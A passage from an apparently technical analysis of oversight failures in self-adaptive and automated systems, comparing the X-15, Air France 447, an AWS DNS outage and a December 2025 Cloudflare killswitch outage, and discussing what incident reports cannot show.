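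Self-reconfiguration contributed to both failures. The service would have kept its addresses if the Enactors had made no changes that night, and the load balancers would have kept their healthy machines if automatic removal had been off. AWS identified the conflict between the Enactors as the root cause. It disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protections against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, which would restrain the automation even if no one had noticed a problem.

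### Cloudflare: when switching something off causes the outage

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, its staff were increasing the amount of each web request that the filter examines, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. They introduced this change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they decided to switch it off, which seemed harmless because the tool did not affect customers' traffic.

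The tool ran test rules through the same system as the live filter. Staff used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems, to turn the tool off. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff followed a well-defined procedure and that the company had used the killswitch successfully in earlier incidents. But they had never applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules.

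The killswitch correctly skipped the rule. The program then tried to collect results from the rules it had not run, found none and returned an error instead of the requested web page. The fault had gone unnoticed in the code for many years. It affected only customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used a particular set of rules, but these customers accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

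The killswitch was controlled through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds, whereas the first change had been rolled out gradually.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The instruction to switch off the test rules begins to spread |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead staff to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff begin to reverse the change |
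| 09:12 | The reversal is complete and traffic returns to normal |

People could see the failure quickly and had an effective way to reverse it. They had no chance to limit it, because the change had reached every server two minutes before the alerts. If the change had gone to 1 per cent of servers first, with a five-minute wait before it went to the rest, the alerts might have arrived while 99 per cent were still working.

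This case is relevant to self-adaptive systems because they need the same kind of killswitch. Cloudflare's system did not change itself, so the case is not evidence about whether self-reconfiguration is dangerous. A killswitch alters the running system and can put it in a state that nobody has tested, yet designers tend to assume that switching something off is safe. Cloudflare planned to give such changes the same health checks and quick rollback as its software updates. It had begun this work after a longer outage on 18 November, which Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* traces to a change in database permissions, but had not finished it by December.

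Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends killswitches, because complex systems will eventually behave in unexpected ways and engineers who can alter a running system are better placed to respond. This is a good reason to keep the switch and test it on every type of rule. For DCAS, engineers could pause each kind of adaptation in turn on a small test installation, then check that the pollers still deliver their readings.

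### Which powers failed

The table sorts the four cases by an overseer's powers to observe, guide, constrain and stop a change.

| Case | Observe | Guide | Constrain | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 | Failed: unreliable instruments, and ground control did not warn the pilot | Failed: unreliable control during the electrical fault | Failed: the gain could rise into the unstable range | Available but not used |
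| Air France 447 | Partly failed: no consistent airspeed | Available, but the crew's inputs led to a stall | Not at issue: the reconfiguration followed its design | Little to stop; the crew did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed |
| AWS | Partly failed: 50 minutes to find the source | No part for a person before a plan took effect | Failed: an outdated check and no adequate limit on removing capacity | Worked for the load balancers, nearly three hours after detection |
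| Cloudflare | Worked: alerts within three minutes | Worked: people chose the change | Failed: the change reached every server at once | The killswitch caused the outage, but reversing the change ended it |

Limits on change failed in three of the four cases, and working limits would probably have helped more than any other missing protection. At AWS the damage was immediate, and at Cloudflare the change had spread before anyone received an alert. A person with a perfect display and a working stop control could have shortened either outage but not prevented it. On the X-15, a person had time to act, but only before the final oscillation began.

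Operators usually had some information about a fault but had to work out what it meant. The X-15's ground controllers had several signs of a fault, and AWS's engineers knew at once that their service was failing. An alarm reading "DNS plan deleted while in use" would have been more useful to AWS than thousands of failed connections, but engineers can design such an alarm only for a fault they have thought of.

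Previous use of a stop or fallback did not guarantee that it would work. Cloudflare had used its killswitch many times, but never on that type of rule. X-15 pilots had used a simulator to see what happened when they let the aircraft's attitude go out of limits, but Adams had to remember to disengage the MH-96 during an extremely high workload. Designers could have made the MH-96 disengage automatically when the pilot took direct control. The Air France crew had a procedure but no training in the flying it required. AWS had no set procedure for recovering from the backlog of server connections, and later planned to test that recovery regularly.

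Another fallback at AWS only partly worked. The customer support website moved to another region as designed. It could also bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But during the outage the checking system responded with invalid information, so the website blocked legitimate customers. A test that only disconnected the checking system would have missed this problem, so tests of a fallback also need to include components that return invalid information.

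### What case reports cannot show

Estimating how often a stop mechanism fails requires both the number of failures and the number of times people used it. Accident reports usually give only the failures. Cloudflare mentions earlier successful uses of its killswitch but doesn't say how many there were. One failure after 20 successful uses would be a serious concern, while one after 2,000 might be acceptable for a mechanism that often prevents worse outages.

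The companies also choose which events to report. AWS promises a public summary when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers. A change that an engineer noticed and reversed in two minutes would probably not qualify, even though readers might learn more from it about successful oversight. These summaries will therefore make intervention look less effective than it is.

The X-15 is unusual because its flights are easy to count. The MH-96 flew 65 times and contributed to one fatal loss. The other two X-15s, which had fixed-gain controllers, made 134 flights without a death. These records are too limited for a useful comparison of the controllers' safety. If one fatal accident were equally likely on any of the 199 flights, it would have happened to the aircraft with the MH-96 about one time in three. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the MH-96's loss rate runs from about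 0.04 to 8.3 per cent per flight.

The MH-96 also flew successfully. In NASA's report, a pilot described the aircraft with the controller as "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during reentry because it left him free to check his instruments and other equipment. Someone who read only the accident investigation might conclude that the MH-96 should never have flown. A reader may need both sources to see that it helped the pilot but could become unstable.

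Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Warning lights came on during the X-15's last flight, and ground control did not abort it. To judge whether aborting whenever the lights came on would have been a good rule, investigators would need to know how often they came on during flights that ended safely. If the rule would have cancelled many sound flights, it might have been hard to follow, and controllers might have learned to ignore the lights.

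Investigators can also disagree about the same event. The original X-15 board suggested that Adams was prone to a form of spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, and put more weight on the aircraft's design and ground control. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* applies later control theory to the accident and describes an adaptive controller that accounts for the limits of the control surfaces. Such a reanalysis can identify a better design, but engineers in the 1960s did not have that theory.

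AWS and Cloudflare wrote detailed reports on their own outages and admitted serious faults, but outsiders can't check these reports as they could an independent investigation. The companies know things that an outsider would struggle to discover, and they also have customers to reassure. A company may report when staff reversed a change without saying what they considered first, who hesitated or whether anyone had raised concerns earlier.

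Operators could fill some of these gaps by recording every use of a stop, fallback or rollback, including drills and successful interventions. A DCAS operator might note what prompted the intervention, how long it took and whether the system behaved as expected afterwards. After a year, the engineers would have a failure rate and could see which kinds of change nobody had yet tried to stop.
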